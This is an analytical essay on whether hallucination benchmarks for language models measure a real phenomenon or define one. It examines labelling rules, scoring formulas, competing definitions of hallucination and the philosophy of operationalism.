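# Do hallucination benchmarks measure a phenomenon or define one? The validity of hallucination metrics for language models

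## What is a hallucination benchmark, and what decides its labels?

A hallucination benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model presents false or unsupported text as fact. It consists of a fixed set of prompts, a rule for labeling each output "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" (some benchmarks use finer grades), and a formula that turns the labels into a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a method reduces hallucination.

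A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how likely each next piece of text is, given what came before. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. The basic process does not check sentences against the world, and a false sentence can be just as likely a continuation as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, all in the right form. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not retained one cannot work it out, but an invented date still fits the form of the sentences it learned from. Kalai and colleagues prove that the standard training objective leads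 to some errors even if the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

Most researchers use "hallucination" loosely to mean output presented as fact that is false or that its source does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but a stored answer that contains only the author's name does not support it, so on one common usage it is a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether falsity or lack of support should decide the label.

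### One question, from prompt to score

Suppose a designer wants to test what models know about local history and writes the question "In what year did the first public library in Velmora open?" (Velmora is an invented town.)

Benchmark designers choose their questions in very different ways. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users, drops the ones that models find easy, and requires that Wikipedia support every answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had an automated agent write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software,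 then filtered them for difficulty. An error rate on any of these sets therefore applies to questions chosen partly because models get them wrong.

The designer also decides what instructions go into the prompt and what tools the model may use. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident and tell them that abstaining is better than being wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions and found that models with search tools answer nearly all of them correctly. They recommend the test only for models without tools, as a measure of what a model can recall.

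Say the model replies: "The first public library in Velmora opened in 1911, in a former grain store."

To label this answer, the designer needs something to compare it with. In a summarisation benchmark, that would be the source document. Here it is a reference answer, "1911", and someone had to decide where to get it and how carefully to check it. Wei and colleagues had two people answer each question independently and discarded the question if they disagreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and from the results they estimate that about 3% of the items are still faulty. Some questions are ambiguous, and some sources conflict. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

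SimpleQA's labelling rule counts an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. In their revised instructions, Haas and colleagues state that extra information does not matter unless it contradicts the reference. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing context in a model's parameters, also grades answers under the name SimpleQA, but under its instructions an answer is incorrect if it adds a false claim. If the Velmora library in fact opened in a former chapel, the reply that mentions a grain store should pass under the instructions of Haas and colleagues and fail under those in *Cortex*.

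Benchmarks also differ in how they label wrong answers that express doubt. If a model replies "I think 1912, but I'm not sure" and the year is wrong, SimpleQA counts the reply as incorrect because it still contradicts the correct answer. *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, classes such replies as errors but not hallucinations, because the model has not presented the answer as fact.

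Finally the designer chooses a formula. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of *attempted* questions answered correctly, and take the harmonic mean. Jackson and colleagues count correct answers ($c$), partially correct answers ($p$), incorrect answers ($i$) and abstentions ($a$), and publish two numbers among others:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\quad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

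The second formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so even a model that knows very little can reach a low rate by declining the questions it cannot answer. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). Two settings of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

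### Where the labels come from

A person could apply the labelling rule to every answer, but this is slow and expensive, so designers mostly automate it. The main sources of labels are these:

- Word overlap: a program measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer and labels it hallucinated if the overlap falls below a threshold.
- An entailment model: a model trained to tell whether one text follows from another labels the answer hallucinated if the reference does not imply it.
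- A judge model: a language model receives the question, the reference and the answer, along with written instructions, and returns a label.
- Human annotators: people read the answer and label it according to guidelines, sometimes with leave to look things up.
- Planted errors: the designer inserts a false statement into a sound text and so knows in advance where the hallucination is.

Labels from a single source can also depend on where the threshold is set. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines several papers that label answers with ROUGE-L, an overlap measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. One paper sets the threshold at 0.3 and others at 0.5. When the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, precision is $1/n$ and recall is 1, so the usual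 form of the measure is $2/(n+1)$. For the Velmora question, "1911" scores 1. "It opened in 1911" scores 0.4, which passes at the lower threshold and fails at the higher one. "The first public library in Velmora opened in 1911" scores 0.2 and fails at both, though it is true.

### Benchmarks that score detectors

The benchmarks so far score models. Others score detectors, which are methods that predict whether an output is hallucinated without seeing the reference answer. A detector might measure how improbable the model's own words were (perplexity), or how much the meaning of its replies varies when it is asked the same question several times (semantic entropy). To test detectors, a researcher has a model answer a set of questions, labels the answers by one of the methods above, and checks whether the detector gives higher suspicion scores to the answers labeled "hallucinated". Because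 the labels serve as the answer key, when a true answer is labeled as hallucinated, a detector loses credit for correctly accepting it and gains credit for flagging it.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of labels can change a detector's measured performance. It compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the same set of answers from the model Mistral to real search queries, perplexity scored 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with labels from a judge model. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, so it ranked slightly below perplexity with the word-overlap labels but well above it with the judge's.

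The judge's labels agreed better with those of human annotators in that study, which is some reason to prefer the scores based on them. Overlap labels may have inflated some detectors' scores. They penalise long answers, as the Velmora arithmetic shows, so a detector that only responds to length will appear to detect falsehoods. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of answer length did about as well as some of the elaborate detectors. But the judge's labels did not always lower the scores. For a Llama model's answers to trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.832 under the judge's labels and 0.769 under overlap labels, so readers can't correct the older results by subtracting a fixed amount.

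### Construct, operational definition and score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and distinguished, in each, the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric, and the claim that the benchmark's makers draw. The phenomenon can be called a construct, a term from psychological testing for the attribute that a test is supposed to measure. An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to detect or measure it. A score is the number that this procedure produces for a particular model.

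For the Velmora benchmark, the construct might be a model's tendency to assert falsehoods about local history. The operational definition would be something like "an answer is hallucinated if this judge model, given these instructions, labels it as contradicting the reference answer". The score might be 23%.

Benchmarks with similar procedures can be intended to measure different things. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, includes a short-question task that it describes as having a lot in common with SimpleQA, but it distinguishes the two because SimpleQA aims to measure factuality. *Cortex* and *SimpleQA Verified* are nearly the reverse case, using one name for two sets of grading instructions. Scores can also change when the model does not. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test in October 2026, most models' scores fell, which the company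 attributes to the new question set.

What a benchmark measures can still be disputed after the benchmark defines it. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define their phenomenon, but that 47.8% of those definitions are contested.

### Two readings of a label

The label "hallucinated" can be read in two ways. It can be treated as evidence that an answer is a hallucination, on the assumption that some answers are hallucinations whatever any benchmark does. The label can then be wrong even when everyone has followed the labeling rule exactly. Alternatively, the label can be treated as correct by definition, because the rule fixes what "hallucinated" means in that benchmark. The general view behind this second reading is operationalism, which holds that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it. On this reading, if the rule includes the judge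 model as well as its written instructions, even a misjudgment by the judge doesn't count as a mistake.

One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. A model answered 8,333, and the original grader marked it incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference to accept anything between 8,199 and 8,365, which made the same answer correct. They describe the change as an improvement in grading. This makes sense on the evidence reading, where the old label misclassified a near miss that deserved to pass. On the definitional reading, neither label was wrong, and Haas and colleagues replaced one concept with another. A defender of that reading can still call the new concept more useful, but has to say what it is more useful for.

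The definitional reading is legitimate in some settings. *Innovation* (2026) uses a mathematical framework that defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true. Labeling a true statement a hallucination is therefore not an error within the framework, and it doesn't weaken the theorems, which are about hallucination as defined.

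The trouble starts with sentences like "this model hallucinates 40% less", which leave the laboratory and reach people who are choosing a model. Part of the trouble is plain arithmetic. Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA results in 2024 for GPT-4o (38.2% correct, 60.8% incorrect, 1.0% not attempted) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.9%, 36.1% and 35.0%). Three reasonable formulas applied to those same labels give three answers:

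| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude "hallucinates less" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 60.8% | 36.1% | 41% |
| questions attempted | 61.4% | 55.5% | 10% |
| questions not answered correctly | 98.4% | 50.8% | 48% |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The announcement gives no rule for labelling a claim as hallucinated or inaccurate.

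Even with a fixed formula, we would still have to deal with the two readings. Two models might answer 1,000 questions like the Velmora one, each with a year as its reference answer, and name the same year on every question, getting 600 wrong. The first model replies in nine-word sentences and the second with the bare year. Word-overlap labels with a threshold of 0.3 mark all 1,000 of the first model's answers as hallucinated, but only 600 of the second's. The claim that the second model hallucinates 40% less is false on the evidence reading, because 400 labels are mistaken and the models are equally unreliable about dates. It is true on the definitional reading, and anyone who ran the benchmark could confirm it, but it gives a hospital or a law firm no reason to expect fewer false dates from the second model.

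## Is there one phenomenon called hallucination?

A hallucination label can be wrong only if "hallucination" refers to something beyond the label itself, and researchers have used the word for different things. They first applied it to translations unrelated to the original sentence, then to summaries with unsupported content, then to false statements about the world, and most recently to software agents' attempts to use buttons or files that don't exist.

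The Latin verb *hallucinari* means "to wander in the mind", as the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) notes, and psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception without an outside stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the computing term to computer-vision research, where a program "hallucinated" when it filled in plausible detail that a blurry picture lacked. The word was then close to praise, because designers wanted their programs to do this.

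### From stray translations to missing buttons

Translation systems occasionally produced fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and in 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed a test for this. The tester translates a sentence, disturbs the system slightly (for example by inserting a meaningless symbol), and translates again. Both translations get a BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which reused the test, counts a hallucination when the normal translation scores at least 20 and the disturbed one at most 3. If the normal translation scores below 20, the disturbed one can't count as a hallucination, even if it is unrelated to the source.

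Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, separated failures that occur only when the input is disturbed from "natural" ones that occur without disturbance. Natural failures include detached translations, which ignore the source, and oscillating ones, which repeat a phrase. They connected the first kind to a theory about how models memorise rare training examples, and traced the second to particular patterns of noise in the training text. So even within translation, one word covered failures with different explanations. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) adds that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in summarisation or question answering, and much rarer.

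For summaries, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed a definition based on support: a summary contains a hallucination if any stretch of it lacks support in the document. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are exempt. They divided hallucinations into two types:

- An **intrinsic** hallucination misrepresents material that is in the source.
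- An **extrinsic** hallucination adds material that the source doesn't contain.

One of Maynez and colleagues' test articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" produced an intrinsic hallucination, because it wrongly combined a person and an office from the article. A system that wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" produced an extrinsic hallucination, because no Nigel appears in the article. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't give the year. Maynez and colleagues call such cases "factual hallucinations" and think them acceptable if they improve the summary.

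They also measured how often additions are true. Three trained annotators read each summary of 500 articles, including some written by machines and some by the articles' own journalists. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, the additions, were erroneous. For the systems of 2020, a claim the article didn't support was therefore usually false. There is little reason to expect the same figure for current models. Even in that study, the systems pretrained on large bodies of text had the highest share of true additions, and models have since been trained on far more.

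Ji and colleagues kept the two names but changed the boundary between them. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. One system described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because it garbles material from the article. But the article doesn't rule out an earlier candidacy, so under the later definition the same words seem to be extrinsic. Two teams could both report "intrinsic hallucination rates" and label this phrase differently without either making a mistake.

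Ji and colleagues also let the "source" vary by task. In summarisation it is the document, in dialogue it may be the earlier conversation, and in question answering they find that researchers mostly treat world knowledge as the source. When world knowledge is the source, "unfaithful to the source" means "false", so "hallucination" comes to mean factual error rather than unsupported text.

Work on agents extended the term "hallucination" again. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it will click "Submit" and tries to. It has acted as if a nonexistent button were there, although it was neither summarising a text nor answering a question.

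### HalluLens and the appeal to training data

Some researchers still define hallucination by support rather than truth. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, and use "factuality" for correctness about the world. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, which gives "extrinsic" a third meaning. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same split.

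Their examples show that hallucination and factual error are different things. A model whose training ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it fits the training data. Another model is given a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, it answers Paris, which is factually correct but still a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

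The benchmark has three new tasks for extrinsic hallucination:

- **PreciseWikiQA** asks 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that models have trained on Wikipedia.
- **LongWiki** asks 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. A model splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues deliberately leave out internet search, because newer information would turn the task into a test of factuality.
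- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about invented animals, medicines, businesses and the like, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Any specific information that the model offers counts as a hallucination.

On PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of the same period, got 27% of its attempted answers wrong but refused 57% of the questions. Bang and colleagues treat these refusals as failures too, since the answers should be in the training data.

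The distinction between hallucination and factuality is much clearer in the definitions than in the labels. Bang and colleagues say that content doesn't count as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. By this definition, a model that gives a wrong date it learned from a forum post hasn't hallucinated. PreciseWikiQA would still label the answer a hallucination, because the judge model compares it with an answer drawn from Wikipedia and doesn't search the rest of the training data. For questions like this, the procedure is nearly the same as a factuality test with Wikipedia as the authority. NonExistentRefusal fits the definition better, since a newly invented name is unlikely to have any support in the training data.

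### A definition with adjustable parts

Liu and colleagues try to cover all of these uses with one definition. They begin with a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination, and one who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues think the two researchers are filling in the same definition differently. It has these parts:

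- $W$, the reference world, is whatever fixes the truth for the task: a document, a database, a web page, or the facts about the real world. Formally it consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed.
- $V$, the view, is the part of $W$ that is relevant to the input $x$ and that the model is supposed to have access to.
- $P$, the conflict policy, settles which source wins when sources disagree.
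- $C(y)$ is the set of separate claims in the output $y$.
- $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ is a function that assigns each claim $c$ the value true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{there is a } c \in C(y) \text{ with } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

In the Holmes example, $W$ could be the passage, with the policy that the passage overrides outside knowledge, or the real world, with the policy that real facts override the passage. The last row of the table shows the answer the model could have given instead.

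| Claim | $W$ = the passage | $W$ = the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | true | false |

The model's reply is a hallucination in the first column and correct in the second. The alternative answer gets the opposite verdicts if we read it as a claim about a real resident of London. Even the "false" in the first column takes interpretation, because the passage gives Holmes an address and someone has to decide that this conflicts with his having no *real* address.

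The definition also applies to the Olympics example. The Tokyo answer is true if $W$ is the training data and false if $W$ is the world in late 2024. The definition makes it clear that Bang and colleagues and their opponents disagree about the choice of $W$, but it doesn't settle which one is right.

### Does it cover the older definitions?

As written, Liu and colleagues' definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so it doesn't quite subsume the earlier definitions, though they say it does. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and a summary states that *China* has started trials. The article neither supports nor contradicts this, so with the article as $W$, the claim is unknown and isn't a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, but it is one under Maynez and colleagues'.

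One way to close the gap is to treat the source as complete, so that whatever it leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues do this in their summarisation example, where one rule is that the article is a complete and authoritative description of events. This makes the claim about China false. But the rule also erases the difference between contradicting the source and adding to it, and it can make unsupported negative statements true. If an article about a company never mentions layoffs, the rule implies that there were none, so a summary that adds "the company announced no layoffs" makes a true claim, although nothing in the article supports it.

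A neater fix is to read every sentence of a summary as a claim about the article. "China has started trials" then means "the article reports that China has started trials", which is false. This reading produces the 2020 definition and also works for detached translations. It works less well for oscillating translations, since a phrase repeated twenty times may not make a claim. It also doesn't fit Lee's test, which compares two outputs from the same system, because it applies to one output at a time.

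These repairs depend heavily on how the designer extracts $C(y)$. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, discusses a basketball report in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter thinks any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue is a hallucination, even if it is literally true. A benchmark that extracts only literal claims will pass the sentence, but one that also extracts the implied claim "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" will fail it.

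Reiter's medical example is harder to fit into the formula. A summary of a consultation contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". At least one must be wrong, even if no one knows which. If the reference world has no information about the family's history, each claim is classed as unknown rather than false, and the formula detects no hallucination. The formula has no rule for contradictions, so a designer should add one.

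So the claim to subsume earlier definitions is roughly right if designers may adjust the truth function and the extraction of claims as needed. But with that much freedom, they could probably find settings to match almost any definition.

### One form, one phenomenon?

"Overdue" also has a unified definition: something is overdue if it hasn't happened by its scheduled time. The definition covers library books, trains and babies once we fill in the schedule. Nobody concludes that these delays have a common cause or a common remedy. A definition with free parameters can be good without settling whether the cases it covers share either one.

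Liu and colleagues do seem to want more than a common form. They describe hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modelling that becomes visible to the user, and they distinguish it from incentive errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Yet their formula depends only on the claims and the reference world, so a false claim counts as a hallucination whichever of these produced it. Liu and colleagues themselves allow that a language model with an excellent internal model of the world could hallucinate by being overconfident. The formula therefore defines false assertion relative to a chosen standard, and whether a faulty world model caused a given assertion is a separate empirical question.

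Liu and colleagues reply to several critics, including Kalai and colleagues, who see hallucination largely as guessing when unsure, which ordinary grading encourages because it gives no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues answer with an agent whose internal model of a web page lacks the Submit button. If the agent is well calibrated, it will admit that it is stuck, but it will still fail the task. They are right, but the example also counts against their definition, because the agent has made no false claim and so hasn't hallucinated by that definition, even though its world model is wrong.

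They argue that retrieving documents won't solve the problem, because retrieval only changes $V$. A model can still misread what it retrieves, and some answers have to be inferred because no document contains them. They also respond to the objection that each field has its own working remedies and so doesn't need a unified definition, arguing that the common structure helps to predict which remedies will transfer. Retrieval greatly reduces errors on factual questions, where $W$ consists of documents, but barely helps when $W$ is the state of a running program.

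This is a good argument for making $W$ explicit. It is a weaker argument for a single phenomenon, since its main prediction is that remedies often won't transfer. Liu and colleagues also accept that a model can become more faithful to documents while getting worse on factual accuracy, "because these measure different things". They say they want to offer a unifying view of existing practice, not proclaim one true definition. For open questions, they recommend a bounded, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and describe the aim as consistency with it. The companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), goes further and uses artificial environments whose construction determines the labels.

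In *Loose Talk Kills* (2016), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a general worry about such unifying projects. She warns of "inference by pun", in which researchers establish a claim with one set of methods, then draw conclusions that only a similar-sounding claim would support. Readers could easily make this mistake with "our method reduces hallucination" if the evidence concerns summaries and they have legal questions in mind. In fairness to Liu and colleagues, stating $W$ every time would protect well against this mistake.

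### What kind of thing is it?

If hallucinations shared a cause, that would be a reason to treat them as one phenomenon. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) traces them to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It argues that transformers produce coherent text by relating words to one another, without any grounding in what exists, and that explanations such as missing data or imperfect training are incomplete. But the same design also produces true sentences, so while it may explain why errors are possible, it can't explain what distinguishes hallucinations from other outputs.

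Researchers tend to propose several more specific causes. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review accounts based on the training objective, on mathematical limits to what any computable model can get right, and on later training that rewards agreement with the user. They regard these accounts as complementary and note that the accounts differ in what mitigation can achieve. Even for translations detached from their source, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) lists rival hypotheses, such as that the system relies too much on the words it has already written or that it fixates on a few words of the source.

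Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, think that the word "hallucination" covers several phenomena. They found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, the definition they favour. To classify such errors, they rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the model picks its words, without adding hints. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if the correct answer ever appears, and a "confabulation" if the model stays confidently wrong throughout.

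The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. By analogy, a model that makes this kind of error has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it, whereas a confabulating model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. Methods for reducing it worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained the hardest to fix even with external knowledge. Signals from inside the model were more informative than its output for detecting confabulations. This is decent evidence that the division matters, but a semantic illusion is by definition an error that some rephrasing corrects, so we should expect changes to the prompt to help with it.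 The findings about external knowledge and internal signals are stronger evidence because the definition doesn't guarantee them.

The boundary also depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries. An additional paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, and a single lucky guess is enough to change the label. In tests by Kim and colleagues, 18% to 24% of confabulations changed category this way, and the labels largely settled after about ten paraphrases. The researchers therefore call the labels diagnostics and don't claim that they are intrinsic properties of a model.

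A third possibility is that there is no single right way to divide hallucination. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, contrast "pinpoint" concepts, such as age, with *Ballung* concepts, such as poverty or health. The philosopher Otto Neurath took the word from the German term for a congested urban area with ill-defined edges. A Ballung concept combines many features, often with no core that every case shares, and different features matter for different uses. Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, applies the idea to machine-learning estimates of poverty, arguing that being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa and that no single index is correct for every policy.

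Hallucination fits this description rather well. Its cluster includes falsity, lack of support, conflict with the input, misplaced confidence and invented entities. A hospital that summarises consultations needs to know about unsupported additions, whether or not they are true. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date mostly cares whether the date is right. Reiter's borderline cases also fit, such as describing a tourist attraction 10 km away as "close".

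But a concept that starts out vague isn't necessarily a Ballung. As Bradburn and colleagues point out, temperature also began as a rough idea, and scientists made it precise by refining their instruments and theories together. One useful test is whether the cases share causes or effects. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, give the example of civil war. Statistical studies of civil wars in general found little or no link to ethnic diversity, which surprised people who had studied individual conflicts. The link had been averaged out across the broad category, and it appeared when one researcher defined a narrower category of ethnic civil war.

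On the evidence so far, hallucination looks more like a group of different errors than a single phenomenon. The causes differ between tasks, remedies transfer poorly from one task to another, and the narrower categories of Kim and colleagues reveal differences that a single rate would hide. A deeper theory of how models store and use knowledge could change this conclusion.

If hallucination is a Ballung concept, it can be represented in the three ways Bradburn and colleagues describe for such concepts: keeping one precise feature and dropping the rest, reporting a table of separate indicators, or combining the indicators into an index. They also say that a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" makes sense, is inappropriate for such a concept as a whole. "This model hallucinates 40% less" is a ratio claim. It can be meaningful for one precise feature, such as the number of dates that conflict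 with a given reference, but then the claim should name that feature.

### Would another word help?

Many researchers are dissatisfied with the word "hallucination." *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review by Maleki and colleagues, collects definitions that range from a "distortion of perception" to statements that the input text doesn't support. Müller and colleagues cite an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found that the word's meaning was drifting and that there was a gap between researchers' definitions and the experience of the people affected. Liu and colleagues think the word is too entrenched to replace. Even so, each proposed replacement reflects a different view of what to measure.

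"Confabulation" is a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory, without any intent to deceive. If models do the same, a tester who finds a false answer also has to show that the model lacked the knowledge or couldn't retrieve it, which takes repeated questioning of the kind Kim and colleagues propose. This is why they use "confabulation" for only one of their categories and "hallucination" for all of them.

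In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 40.46% of the researchers chose the term "fabrication." The word suggests content with no basis, such as an invented court case or the features of a bookstore that doesn't exist. A benchmark for fabrication would have to check where a claim came from. Simply comparing answers with a reference would overcount fabrications, because it would include popular myths that the model repeated but didn't make up.

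The term "bullshit" departs furthest from existing benchmarks. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object that "hallucination" suggests to the public that these systems see the world and misrepresent it. They take their alternative from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defines bullshit by the speaker's indifference to the truth. It "need not be false", he writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*. In their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that ChatGPT is therefore bullshitting even when it says true things.

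If they are right, an error rate can't measure the phenomenon, because a model that gets every answer right could be as indifferent to truth as one that gets half of them wrong. And if all chatbot output is bullshit, the concept applies equally to every model and can't help anyone choose between them. One could still try to test for indifference, for example by changing the evidence and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Müller and colleagues cite research in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers. This is hard to reconcile with complete indifference, although a model that has information about whether its answers are likely to be correct doesn't necessarily pass it on to the user.

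## Can a measuring procedure define what it measures?

If researchers can't agree on what "hallucination" means, they could define it separately for each benchmark, as the definitional reading of a label does. That reading is based on operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927).

Bridgman had a practical reason to care about the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his Harvard laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. Until he devised new gauges, it wasn't obvious what a claim about such a pressure meant. He drew a similar lesson from Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, although nobody had specified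 how to tell.

Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a table by laying a ruler along it. We can't do that with the distance to the moon, so we time how long light takes to get there and back. This doesn't work for most stars, because the light would take far too long to return, so astronomers rely on longer chains of inference. He concluded that these are different concepts with a shared name. He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", so a different set of operations gives a different concept, which strictly speaking should have its own name.

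His one concession was that scientists may keep the single word "length" if the two procedures agree, within experimental error, on the distances both can measure. But he regarded this as a practical convenience, since such agreement doesn't prove that the procedures measure the same thing.

The concession hardly helps hallucination benchmarks. Word-overlap labels and a judge's labels differ for the same answers, and the two sets of grading instructions called SimpleQA can also produce different labels. By Bridgman's standard, what each procedure measures needs its own name. A consistent operationalist can say that each benchmark defines its own kind of hallucination, but can't then claim that a new method reduces hallucination in general.

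### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to benchmarks, the operationalist's argument goes roughly like this:

1. In any benchmark, a labelling rule fixes which outputs count as hallucinated.
2. Researchers can find out whether an output is a hallucination only by applying some such rule.
3. So, within a benchmark, "hallucinated" means whatever its rule picks out.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what we include in the rule. Written instructions leave room for judgment, so two annotators, or two runs of the same judge model, can follow them and disagree. If the rule includes everything that affects the outcome, down to the judge's random choices on a particular run, it does fix the label, but then a second run would define a second concept. Bridgman saw this problem when he asked how to measure a moving streetcar with a metre stick, and whether it mattered if the measurer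 jumped on from behind or from the front. To call two runs the same test, we have to decide which details matter, and it's hard to decide that without some idea of what the test is for.

An operationalist could define the label as the majority verdict of 100 runs, which seems fair, so some version of the first premise is probably right. But that premise doesn't establish much by itself. An exam's marking scheme determines which answers earn a point, but students can still complain that the scheme is wrong.

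The phrase "some such rule" makes the second premise ambiguous. If it covers only the labelling rules of benchmarks, the premise is false, because a resident of Velmora could walk to the library and read the date above the door. If it covers any way of finding out, including the resident's walk, the premise is true but nearly trivial, and it gives the benchmark's rule no special status. The physicist Henry Margenau raised much the same dilemma for Bridgman. Operationalism is trivial if "operations" include mental and paper-and-pencil work, and too restrictive if they include only laboratory procedures.

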